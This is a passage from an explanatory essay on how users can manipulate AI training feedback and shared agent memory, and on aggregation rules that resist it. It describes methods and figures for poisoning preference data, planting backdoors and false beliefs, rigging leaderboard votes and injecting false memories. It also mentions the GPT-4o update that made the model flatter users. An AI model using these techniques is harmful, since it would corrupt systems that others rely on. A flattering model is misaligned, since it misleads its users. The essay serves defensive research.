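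A developer might compromise by weighting each person by the square root of their number of comparisons. The heavy user's share would then be about 3%, but she could raise it to nearly 10% by splitting her work among ten accounts. Any scheme that gives a person's 500th comparison less weight than their first has this weakness, since the 500th comparison can become the first one on a new account. Weighting every comparison equally avoids this but lets heavy users dominate. Unless the developer can tell which accounts belong to the same person, it has to choose between limiting heavy users and removing the reward for fake accounts.

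A developer could also choose which users to ask. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which aim to make a small group representative of a whole population. A coalition then can't gain influence by volunteering in large numbers. But this works only if most of the people invited take part. Suppose a coalition makes up 0.1% of a developer's million users, and the developer invites 10,000 users at random. About ten coalition members will be invited. If all ten reply but only 1% of the others do, the coalition supplies about 9% of the answers. The developer may have to pay people to get enough replies.

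### Copies of answers

Someone can also influence the result by adding nearly identical answers, which voting theorists call clones, to the set people judge. Ordinary RLHF ranks answers by their Borda score, so each answer's position depends on which other answers it is compared with. Adding copies of an answer that loses easily therefore helps the answers that beat it.

Procaccia and colleagues give an example with three answers and three types of people. Type 1 (40% of the population) ranks the answers a, b, c; type 2 (30%) ranks them c, a, b; and type 3 (30%) ranks them b, c, a. Each type's scores for its first, second and third choices are ln 100, ln 10 and ln 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model everyone prefers their first choice to their second about 91% of the time. The table shows the sum of each answer's expected win rates against all the answers in the set, including 0.5 against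 itself.

| | With a, b and c | After adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The best answer changes from a to b, though nobody has changed their mind. Answer b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats c only 45% of the time, so b gains more from being compared with c twice.

People who rate answers usually can't add their own, but they may be able to influence which ones appear by choosing the prompts or asking for new answers until the assistant produces the kind they want. Procaccia and colleagues point out that crowdworkers who helped train Anthropic's models could talk to them about any topic. Clones can also arise by accident, since language models often produce similar answers.

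Their paper calls a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently similar copy of an answer barely changes the reward model. For any set of answers and any tolerance δ above zero, there must be a distance ε such that adding a copy within ε of an existing answer changes none of the old scores by more than δ. The copy's score must also be within δ of the original's. The definition assumes that the comparisons match people's true preferences exactly, so it excludes changes that come from having more data.

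Ordinary RLHF fails even when the copies are exact, as the example shows. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but this would miss a copy with one adjective changed. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose giving similar answers less weight. They place the answers in a space where similar ones lie close together, for instance with numerical embeddings of the text. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

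If a square with sides of length 1 has answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone then adds a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. The copy takes most of its weight from the original. Their combined weight is 0.42, not far from the 0.375 the original had alone, and it approaches 0.375 as the copy moves closer to the original. The paper proves that this method meets the definition if people's scores change gradually from one answer to a similar one.

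The paper also tests the method on descriptions of Paris. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, ordinary training gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies, descriptions of art scored highest. The weighted method gave each topic about the same score in both cases.

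Procaccia and colleagues say that this single synthetic case doesn't show how often clones cause trouble in practice. Their proof also needs many comparisons of each pair, while a real labeler often judges two answers that nobody will see again. They suggest grouping similar answers first.

A determined manipulator could also adapt by adding strange answers instead of copies, since the method gives the most weight to answers that are unlike any others. The method also doesn't protect against copies of voters, because it has no information about who made each comparison.

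### Vote rigging on a public leaderboard

The best evidence on how many votes such manipulation takes comes from studies of Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to visitors' votes. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The studies concern the ranking of finished models, not the training of an assistant, so they don't show that the same number of votes would change a model's behavior.

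To vote for a particular model, a manipulator first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did this with more than 95% accuracy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). In an offline simulation of the leaderboard, they needed roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient method. With more than 190 models on the site, each appeared in only about 1% of new contests, so a manipulator who waited for a target model to appear would waste most of their time. But every vote feeds into the same set of scores, so a vote between two other models can also help the target, for instance by lowering the score of a rival just above it. Starting from about 1.7 million past votes, the researchers raised models' positions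 with only hundreds of rigged votes. The square root of 1.7 million is about 1,300, so both results are in the range expected from the theory of close contests, although the site's voters and contests don't match its assumptions.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) studies removing votes instead. Its method searches for the few votes whose removal would change the ranking most. In a set of about 57,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing about two votes (0.003%) was enough to change the top model. This is a worst case, since the votes were chosen for their effect, and it mainly shows how close the top two models were.

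Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with its developers on further defences, including CAPTCHAs and logins, and estimated that these would make an attack much more expensive. The developers could also compare suspicious votes with a large public record of how people judge the same models. A company that trains an assistant on private feedback may have no such record, and its users already know which assistant they are rating.

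## Experiments with planted feedback in language models

Unlike votes on Chatbot Arena, which only change a ranking, votes on an assistant's answers can change the assistant. Since 2023, researchers have studied this by training language models on poisoned feedback, which is planted to make the trained model behave as the sender wants. Because the researchers trained the models themselves, their results show how false feedback affects training but give little evidence of what a company's filters would catch before training.

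### Attackers with access to the data

The early experiments mostly gave the attacker more access than a user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied a dishonest annotator who writes prompts and labels harmful answers as better in order to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. About 5% of the comparisons had to be false for the backdoor to survive both reward model training and the reinforcement learning that followed. The attacker in *RLHFPoison* (2023) could only flip the labels on selected pairs of existing answers, and did so to make a model write longer answers.

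In 2024, several groups made attacks work with less poisoned data. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* also flipped comparisons, and in the most extreme case, flipping 0.3% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed every time. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues let the attacker add whole comparisons, including the text of both answers. Adding comparisons equal to 1% to 5% of the dataset made a model mention a chosen name in a favourable or unfavourable light. *PoisonBench*, which compared many models, found that the effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share and that larger models weren't reliably harder to poison. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the training method also matters, since their backdoor required poisoning only 0.5% of the data under direct preference optimization (DPO) but at least 4% under RLHF with a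 separate reward model.

Even 0.5% of a million comparisons is 5,000, and an ordinary user can't relabel other people's comparisons or write the assistant's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies.

### A user who can only write prompts and vote

The experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Hilel and colleagues updated it with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and doesn't need pairs of answers. KTO keeps track of how far training has changed the probability of an answer y to a prompt x:

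r(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) after training / P(y | x) before training ].

A thumbs-up raises r and a thumbs-down lowers it. Since users can vote only on answers the model has given, one might expect that an attacker could only reinforce what the model already does. One might also expect a vote to affect only conversations similar to the one it was cast in.

But votes spread to other conversations, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. In a simple linear model, the score of an answer is a weighted sum of the features of its context. If a vote in context A moves the weights by a step of size η in the direction of A's features, the score of the same answer in context B changes by

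η × (features of A · features of B).

Suppose each context has ten features with a value of 1, and A and B share eight of them. With η = 0.01, the score rises by 0.10 in A and by 0.08 in B, although nobody voted in B. A neural network behaves in much the same way for one small training step, with gradients in place of features. An attacker's question about an animal, asked in a contrived conversation, has a lot in common with another user's plain question about that animal.

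The first test used two invented animals, the wag and the drizzle. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users, and 200 came from the attacker. Hilel and colleagues showed the model pairs of statements and counted how often it gave the planted claim a higher probability than a normal answer. Before training, this happened about 5% of the time.

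In a comparison experiment, the attacker could write training examples directly. The planted claim then won 97% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 93% of open questions, where the model had to write its own answer. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

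| Attacker's access | Choice between two statements | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Writes prompts and votes | 51% to 65% | No effect with 1,000 to 5,000 training examples; 16% when 5,000 of 10,000 were planted |

The attacker who could only write prompts and vote did much worse. The two figures for the choice between statements come from two versions of the attack. The version with conversations closer to the test questions did better, as expected from the linear example. Even so, 51% is about chance when there are two statements to choose from. The votes had removed the model's preference for the normal answer but created little preference for the false one.

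The attack's effect on invented facts nearly disappeared on the open questions, which are closer to what users see. GPT-4o graded these answers, mainly on whether they repeated the planted claim and partly on subtler signs of influence. For the open questions, Hilel and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from collapsing. The 51% and 65% may therefore come from a more aggressive update than a developer would release.

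Insecure code was an easier target. The attacker wanted the model to switch off a security check in programs that connect to a financial website. With 40% of 5,000 examples planted, the insecure version won 53% of the time, up from 0–3%. The revised paper reports a 60% success rate in the open-ended test. This may be because the model could presumably already write the code either way, so the votes only had to make one habit more common, whereas it had to learn about the wag from scratch. But the code experiment also used a larger planted share than the first test.

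Hilel and colleagues also tested whether honest feedback dilutes the attack. They planted four false financial headlines, such as one reporting a one-day 9% fall in the S&P 500, and varied the number of planted and ordinary examples. They did 240 training runs for each combination. The figures show how often the model preferred the false headline to a true statement.

| Ordinary examples | No planted examples | 1,000 planted examples |
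|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Using five times as much ordinary feedback cut the planted share from a third to an eleventh, but the rise shrank only from 58 percentage points to 41, so the attack remained largely effective. However, the ordinary examples were about other subjects, and Zephyr had already learned from that dataset in its original training. No simulated user voted honestly on answers about the S&P 500, as real users would, especially if the assistant announced a crash.

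The result also depends on the training method. When Hilel and colleagues repeated their basic experiments with DPO, they got success rates of only 11% and 5%. The revised abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* says that the effects persist under both methods, but the DPO effects are small. These low rates contrast with the finding by Pathmanathan and colleagues that DPO is especially easy to poison. Their attacker could alter the training data directly, so a method's vulnerability can depend on the kind of attacker.

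### How much feedback one user would need

The abstract attributes the attack to "a single user", but no real user took part. A script generated the planted examples, which made up a tenth of the training data in the first test and two-fifths in the code test. The phrase is accurate in the sense that the attacker needs no special access or accomplices, but the tests don't show whether one person could supply enough votes.

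Suppose a developer trains on a million votes. If an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the votes, one person would need 100,000 votes to reach 10%. At 500 votes a month, the rate of the heavy user in an earlier example, that would take more than 16 years. If success depends on the number of planted votes, the same person could supply the 200 votes of the first test in under two weeks.

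The strongest evidence for the second possibility comes from a different stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models a backdoor, which made them write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

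For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. An attack that needs a fixed number of documents, rather than a fixed share, doesn't get harder as the dataset grows, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to plant them. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. They also suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

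Their second set of experiments is closer to how developers turn a model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example answers, including poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed to teach this behavior. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

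Souly and colleagues didn't test votes or comparisons, which could plausibly give similar or different results. They may be similar because preference training also adjusts a model's weights step by step, and a large model may pick up a pattern from few votes as it does from few documents. The headline experiment supports this possibility, because cutting the planted share by almost three-quarters removed less than a third of the effect.

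A planted document contained about 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), all chosen by the attacker, whereas a vote carries a single bit of information about text the model wrote itself. KTO and DPO also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point.

A backdoor trigger has another advantage over most steering because nothing in the clean data contradicts it. Honest text never contains the trigger, so more of it does little to unteach the behaviour. An invented animal has a similar advantage. But a user who wants shorter answers or a different political slant competes with everyone else who votes on the same thing. Suppose 10,000 honest users compare two answers and 60% of them prefer the first. If 200 planted votes all go to the second, the first answer's share falls only to 58.8%. If nobody else had compared the two answers, those 200 votes would be the only ones.

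The number of planted votes probably matters most for subjects that few people ask about, while their share of the votes matters most for subjects that many people ask about. This would make an assistant's answers about a small company or obscure software easier to steer than its general manner. No published experiment has tested this directly by adding honest votes on the subject the attacker targets.

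A planted effect also has to survive later training. Souly and colleagues tested a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and found that the behaviour slowly faded as they kept training the model on clean data. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the full process that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Frequent retraining might weaken the effect of old planted votes, but it would also give an attacker more chances to add new ones.

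### What developers do with votes

The best-documented case of votes changing a deployed assistant is still the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update's changes, including a new signal from users' votes, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The effect of the votes therefore depended on the other signals OpenAI weighed them against. In KTO, as Hilel and colleagues used it, the model learns only from votes.

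The episode confirms that ordinary users' votes can influence a model that millions of people use, and that the result can get past a company's checks before release. But mass feedback caused the drift, so the episode doesn't show whether a few people could have steered the model. OpenAI's write-up doesn't say how much weight the votes carried, how many people cast them, or how much any one account could contribute, all of which one would need to know to apply the experiments to ChatGPT.

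Cursor reports that Tab handles 400 million requests a day. A programmer who rejected 1,000 suggestions in a day to influence the model would account for at most 0.00025% of them, which is close to the share of planted text in the training data of the largest models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. A rejected suggestion is a much weaker signal than a document written to poison a model, so the similarity proves little, but a tiny share alone does not guarantee safety.

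Hilel and colleagues contacted major providers about the attack and acknowledge that private filters may already stop it. Their tests covered one small model, two invented facts, four headlines and one security flaw. The tests did not include a filter, a cap on how much an account could contribute, or a training method built to withstand corrupted data.

### Assistants that share a memory

Users can also steer an assistant through shared memory, with no votes or retraining. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, which are models that can take actions such as searching a database. Each had a memory shared between users: one agent shopped online, one answered questions about medical records, and one answered exam questions. The attacker had no more access than any other user. When other people later asked about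 the patient, medicine, product or exam term that the attacker had picked, the agents followed the attacker's false reasoning 76.8% of the time on average.

In most cases, answers on other subjects stayed about as good as before. The exam agent was the exception, with a drop of 10 percentage points.

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary queries while keeping the number of hostile ones the same. MIMIC-III and eICU are collections of hospital records.

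| Ordinary queries | MIMIC-III | eICU | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Honest use weakened the attack on one dataset and hardly affected it on the other two. This may be because an agent retrieves only the few stored entries most similar to the new question, so entries about other subjects never displace the planted one. Dong and colleagues note that questions about MIMIC-III tend to be short and similar across patients, which makes the agent more likely to retrieve an honest entry instead. Honest entries seem to crowd out a false one only when they are on nearly the same subject, much as with votes.

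However, these memories were small. Each attack used 10 or 15 hostile queries, so even with 100 ordinary queries, the attacker had sent about 13% of the total. A memory built by thousands of people might contain several honest entries for common questions but none for rare ones.

*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on agents in shared workspaces, where one participant's ordinary-looking messages later affect what the agent does for others. This can also happen unintentionally. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and when a colleague who means the calendar year asks how many patients there were last year, it gives him the wrong number without warning.

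Yang and colleagues wrote harmless conventions of this kind and paired each with related tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, could otherwise complete. The conventions changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers picked pairs that were likely to clash, so these rates don't measure how often such mix-ups happen in an office, but they do show that an agent often mistakes one person's preference for a general rule. The first user was honest, so this isn't steering, but a strategic user could get the same result by stating a preference as if it were a fact about the data.

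The researchers then had a language model remove personal preferences and local conventions from each entry before the agent stored it. In a workspace where the shared memory was a record of conversations, this cut the rate from 57% to 6%. On the eICU records, where the memory also held program code, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%. A rule such as rounding costs to the nearest whole number can remain in the code after the model has removed it from the text.

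Reserving places for the current user's own preferences reduces other users' influence but doesn't eliminate it. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested an arrangement in which the agent reserves seven of ten places for the current user's preferences and fills the rest from other users. An audit of failed tasks found that the agent had still sometimes applied somebody else's preferences. Without the reservation, the current user's preferences filled fewer than two of the ten places on average, and performance fell.

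Deleting a bad entry may not undo its effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a deletion has to reach every copy other agents have derived from the entry, and that researchers rarely test whether it does.

Giving each user a separate memory prevents one user from directly planting entries that affect others. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with simulated users in which either separate stores or a check on who owned each entry could stop one user's data from leaking to another. Those experiments were about privacy, but the same separation blocks steering. Dong and colleagues warn that an attacker could still reach another person's memory by taking over their account. Separation also prevents the agent from reusing a solution that one honest user found when another has the same problem.

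## Medians and other aggregation rules that limit each user's pull

Separate memories keep users' entries apart, but a developer who trains one model for everyone still has to merge users' reports. The simplest way to limit each user's influence is to take the median of those reports instead of the mean.

### Why honesty pays on a single scale

In the example with eleven people and their answer lengths, the two middle reports are 4 and 5 if one leaves out the woman who wants 9. If she reports anything above 5, the median is 5. If she reports anything below 4, it is 4, and if she reports a number in between, the median is that number. More generally, if the other 2m reports in ascending order are x₁ to x₂ₘ and hers is r, then

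median = min(max(r, xₘ), xₘ₊₁).

She can choose any point from xₘ to xₘ₊₁, but she can't move either end. If her favourite lies in this range, an honest report gets her that point. If it lies above the range, an honest report gets her the upper end, and every other point she could reach is farther below her favourite. The reverse holds if her favourite lies below the range. Honesty is therefore her best choice whatever the others report, a result the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1980.

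She must have a single best point and like settings less the farther they are from it in either direction, though she can dislike answers that are too long more or less than answers that are too short. Suppose instead that she most wants a full essay of length 9 but prefers 4 to 5 because she can at least skim a 4. An honest report gets her 5, and a report of 4 gets her 4, so she gains by lying.

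When the number of users is even and the developer takes the midpoint of the two middle reports, a user can also gain by misreporting. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two people who want 0 and 1. If both report truthfully, the result is 0.5, but the first person can bring it down to 0 by reporting −1. Moulin's remedy was to add a fictitious voter, which makes the number odd.

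### Several features at once

A developer who has to set length, tone and emoji use could take a separate median for each. If a person's satisfaction is the sum of separate amounts for each feature, the argument above applies to each feature. As with separate votes on each issue, the argument fails if the features interact.

Taking the median of each feature separately can also give a result that nobody likes. If three users each want a different one of three features, their ideals are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every feature is 0, which leaves each user at a distance of 1 from their ideal. Setting every feature to 1/3 would reduce each user's distance to about 0.82.

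The geometric median, which handles all the features together, is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reports. On a single scale, it is the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe it as a tug of war in which each voter pulls the result towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is. The result settles where the pulls cancel out.

A user can still gain by changing the direction of her pull. Suppose one user wants (0, 0), another wants a point very far along the first axis, and a third wants (0, 1.73). The result is the point where their three equal pulls cancel, which happens only if the pulls are 120 degrees apart. If everyone is honest, that point is about (0.50, 0.87), which is 1.00 away from the third user's ideal. If she reports (0, 2.60) instead, the result moves to about (0.75, 1.30), which is only 0.87 away from her ideal.

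Her honest distance is about 1.15 times her distance after the lie. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategyproof if, for every voter and every set of reports,

distance if honest ≤ (1 + α) × distance after any lie.

They prove that no value of α works for the geometric median. The proof needs the liar's ideal to be in a very precise place, so they think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. They also show that in five or more dimensions, if many other voters draw their reports independently from a smooth distribution, the gain from lying is very likely to stay below a limit that depends on the distribution.

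A user gains more by lying when opinions are polarised along some features and the user cares most about those features. The best lie tends to shift the report towards the features that already divide people. If everybody lies this way, the reports look more polarised, which strengthens the incentive to lie, and voters may end up ignoring every other feature. A developer can weaken the pull along polarised features by rescaling the features before computing the geometric median and reversing the rescaling afterwards.

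The geometric median keeps the median's resistance to extreme reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that a group must include at least half the voters to move the geometric median wherever they like, while a single voter can do that to an uncapped mean.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

These rules assume that people report their ideals directly, but labelers usually only choose between answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed their median method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, for such comparisons. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features and has four steps.

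1. For each labeler, the developer finds the weights that make that person's recorded choices most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, the developer draws a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeler was using. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that the comparisons tested often and wide in directions they rarely tested.
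3. The developer picks one point from each confidence set and takes the median of every feature's weight separately. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set of possible medians.
4. For every policy, meaning a complete pattern of behaviour, the developer works out its value under the least favourable of these medians. The assistant gets the policy whose worst case is best.

For example, three labelers might have estimated weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.4 on a single feature, which the assistant can set anywhere from −1 to 1. If each estimate could be off by up to 0.2 either way, the true median lies between 0.1 and 0.5. It must be positive, so the assistant sets the feature to 1. If each estimate could be off by up to 0.4, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7, and the safest setting is 0.

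That caution gives the second labeler a reason to lie. If her true weight is 0.3 and she answers as if it were 1, the possible medians run from 0.1 to 0.9, and the assistant sets the feature to 1, so she gains 0.3. With more comparisons, the margin would shrink and an honest report would achieve the same result.

This is why the method is only approximately strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, labeler i's gain from lying is at most

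C × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here d is the number of features, k the number of labelers and n the number of comparisons each labeler makes. If n quadruples, the limit halves. The constant C grows quickly with the strength of people's preferences, because someone who almost always picks the same answer reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. C contains a factor of about 5 if the largest possible score is 1, and about 150 if the largest possible score is 5.

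The remaining symbol, κᵢ, measures how well the labeler's comparisons cover everything the assistant might do. Write z for a policy's average features and Σᵢ for the average of xxᵀ, where x is the difference in features between the two answers in a comparison. Then

κᵢ = the largest value of √(zᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ z) over all policies.

Suppose there are two features, and every comparison changes one of them by 1. If half the comparisons test each feature, κᵢ is 2. If only 1% of them test the second feature, κᵢ is about 10, and the developer needs 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

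Guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good data only about the best policy. Here the data have to cover all policies, because a liar may try to steer the assistant towards a policy far from the best one. If a developer only needs honesty to be the best strategy when everyone else is honest, the data only have to cover the policy that honest reports would produce. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that labelers can't influence κᵢ, since it depends only on the pairs they see. This holds for paid labelers who are assigned pairs, but not necessarily for ordinary users, who choose their own prompts.

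The number of features is a practical obstacle. A developer who describes each answer with 4,000 numbers from inside a language model would need 400,000 comparisons from each person to bring √(d/n) down to 0.1. At 500 comparisons a month, collecting them would take about 67 years.

The preprint's proof also has a gap. It treats each feature separately, but an ellipsoid can tie uncertainty about one feature to uncertainty about another. Suppose there are two features and three labelers. The first labeler's weights are (−1, −1), and the second's lie in a thin strip from (0.1, −0.35) to (1, 1). The third labeler's true weights are (1, 1), and she has made so many comparisons that the weights she reports are known almost exactly. If she is honest, the best worst-case policy sets the features to about 1 and −2/3, which is worth 1/3 to her. If she reports (0.1, 1), the policy becomes about 1 and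 0, which is worth 1. Her gain comes from uncertainty about the second labeler, so more data from the third won't remove it, and κᵢ does not measure it. The bound seems to need a further assumption, such as confidence sets that treat every feature separately.

### When the median becomes a majority vote

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average features of all possible policies fill a hyperrectangle, which is a box with any number of dimensions. The assistant can then set each feature anywhere in its range, whatever it does with the others. With weights θ and a range of −1 to 1, a policy's value is

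θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_d z_d,

and the assistant maximises it by setting zⱼ to 1 where θⱼ is positive and to −1 where θⱼ is negative. The size of the weights makes no difference.

If the developer knows the reported weights exactly, the median for a feature is positive whenever more than half the labelers give it a positive weight. The method is then a majority vote on each feature, so nobody has a reason to lie. It also blocks the most damaging lie in the earlier examples, because the median weight stays at 0 if one labeler out of eleven reports a weight of 10 on a feature nobody else cares about.

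Ordinary RLHF can come close to an honest rule of this sort when every question the assistant faces has only two options. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with truthful labels, the gap between RLHF and such a rule shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive on every question.

The box is a strong assumption about an assistant, because it requires that answers can be as short as possible and as detailed as possible at once. It also rules out moderate tastes, because every feature goes to one end of its range unless the votes balance. To represent someone who likes medium-length answers best, the developer would have to add a feature such as length squared. But the assistant can't vary length and length squared independently, so the policies would no longer fill a box.

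Without the box, the median can reward lying even if the developer has unlimited data. Take the two answers from an earlier example, a with features (1/2, 1/2) and b with features (3/4, 0). Three labelers have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.6, 0.2).

| | Median weights | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| First labeler reports (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.45 |

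The first labeler likes the second feature, but she prefers b to a because b has more of the first. By pretending not to care about the second feature, she gets b, which is worth 0.75 to her, instead of a, which is worth 0.70.

When the box assumption holds, the method, like majority voting, can ignore a minority's strong preferences. In the earlier example, the ten blind users give image descriptions a weight of 0.9, and the other ninety users give them a weight of −0.05. The median is −0.05, so the assistant never describes images, and total welfare is −4.5 instead of 4.5. The median would be the same even if each blind user's weight were 1,000.

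The pessimistic step can reduce this effect for a while. A weight of −0.05 is so close to zero that a developer needs roughly 1,600 comparisons on this feature from each person to be confident of its sign. Until then, the safest setting is halfway, which gives a total welfare of 0, and collecting enough data to learn the sign would make the group worse off.

### Does the median approach the mean?

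Kleine Buening and colleagues nevertheless say that their method approaches the best possible welfare as labelers and data are added. Their limit on the average welfare lost is

C × √(d log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × (coverage of the best policy).

The second part comes from estimation error. Because of the factor k, it vanishes only if each labeler's number of comparisons grows faster than k². This requirement may be stricter than necessary, since estimation error can't move the median on a single feature further than the largest error in any labeler's weight.

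The first part depends on a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights gets closer to their mean as k grows. The lemma assumes that the weights are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails. It doesn't assume that the distribution is symmetric, and without that assumption the lemma is false. Suppose 70% of labelers have a weight of 0 on a feature and 30% have a weight of 1. In a large group the median is 0 and the mean is 0.3, and adding labelers doesn't bring the two values closer.

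The proof wrongly assumes that half the labelers are unlikely to be far below the mean, which is what it would take for the median to be far below it. In this example, that is nearly certain because 70% of users are 0.3 below the mean. If the population were symmetric, its median would equal its mean, but even that isn't always enough. If half the users have a weight of −1 and half have a weight of 1, the mean approaches 0 as more users are sampled, while the median of an odd number of users is always −1 or 1. The population also needs enough people with weights near the middle.

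A gap between the median and the mean reduces welfare only if their signs differ, because otherwise the assistant behaves the same way. If every weight in the 70–30 example were 0.1 lower, the mean would be 0.2 and the median −0.1. The assistant would set the feature to −1, and average welfare would be −0.2 instead of 0.2, however many users there were. The earlier statement that the share of welfare lost shrinks in proportion to √(d/k) therefore holds only for populations in which the median approaches the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the claim of convergence in their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, where they mention assumptions about policy coverage but not about symmetry.

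### Trimming and outlier correction

A developer can guard against vandals with a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the reports at each end and averages the rest. In the example with eleven people, dropping two reports at each end gives a setting of 4.71. Up to two false reports, about 18% of the total, can move that setting only by a limited amount, however extreme they are.

Some users can still gain by exaggerating under trimming. Someone who wants 6 can report 7 and raise the setting to 4.86. Trimming also removes honest people with unusual needs. If the developer trims 10% of the hundred users at each end to withstand ten vandals, the trim excludes all ten blind users, and the average weight on image descriptions falls from 0.045 to −0.05. This happens because the rule uses only the numbers, which don't show whether an extreme value comes from a vandal or an honest user.

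Other researchers have built protection against false data into RLHF itself. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Mandal and colleagues assumes that an attacker can manipulate a share ε of the samples, including both the behaviour shown and the choice between the two options. Because ε is a share of samples rather than people, a method designed for ε = 5% would not cover the heavy user in the earlier example, who supplied 10% of all comparisons.

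*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* instead treats false labels as rare outliers. In its simplest form, the idea is to give every comparison its own correction c,

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + c])),

and to charge a penalty of λ × |c| for using it. The correction stays at zero unless the fitted model would give the recorded choice a probability below 1 − λ. Without the correction, a choice pulls harder on the scores the less probable the model makes it, and the pull can approach 1. The correction limits it to λ.

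Suppose 90 people prefer one answer and 10 honestly prefer another. Ordinary RLHF learns that the second answer wins 10% of the time. With λ = 0.6, the model learns 6.7%, because each dissenter's pull is capped at 0.6 instead of reaching 0.9. The method assumes that few labels are false, but its general form doesn't specify what share. Reducing the 10's influence would be an improvement if they were vandals, but the comparisons alone don't show whether they are vandals or honest dissenters.

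### A limit on each voter's influence

Medians and trimmed means work only if most reports on each question are honest. Real feedback is sparse, so a vandal may be the only person who has rated a particular answer. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires that removing any one voter changes no answer's score by more than a chosen amount L. F malicious voters can then shift a score by at most F × L, even if nobody else has rated that answer. Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition, because the only person to rate an answer can set either to any value.

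The quadratically regularized median does meet it. It is the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + (sum of the distances from z to each reported score).

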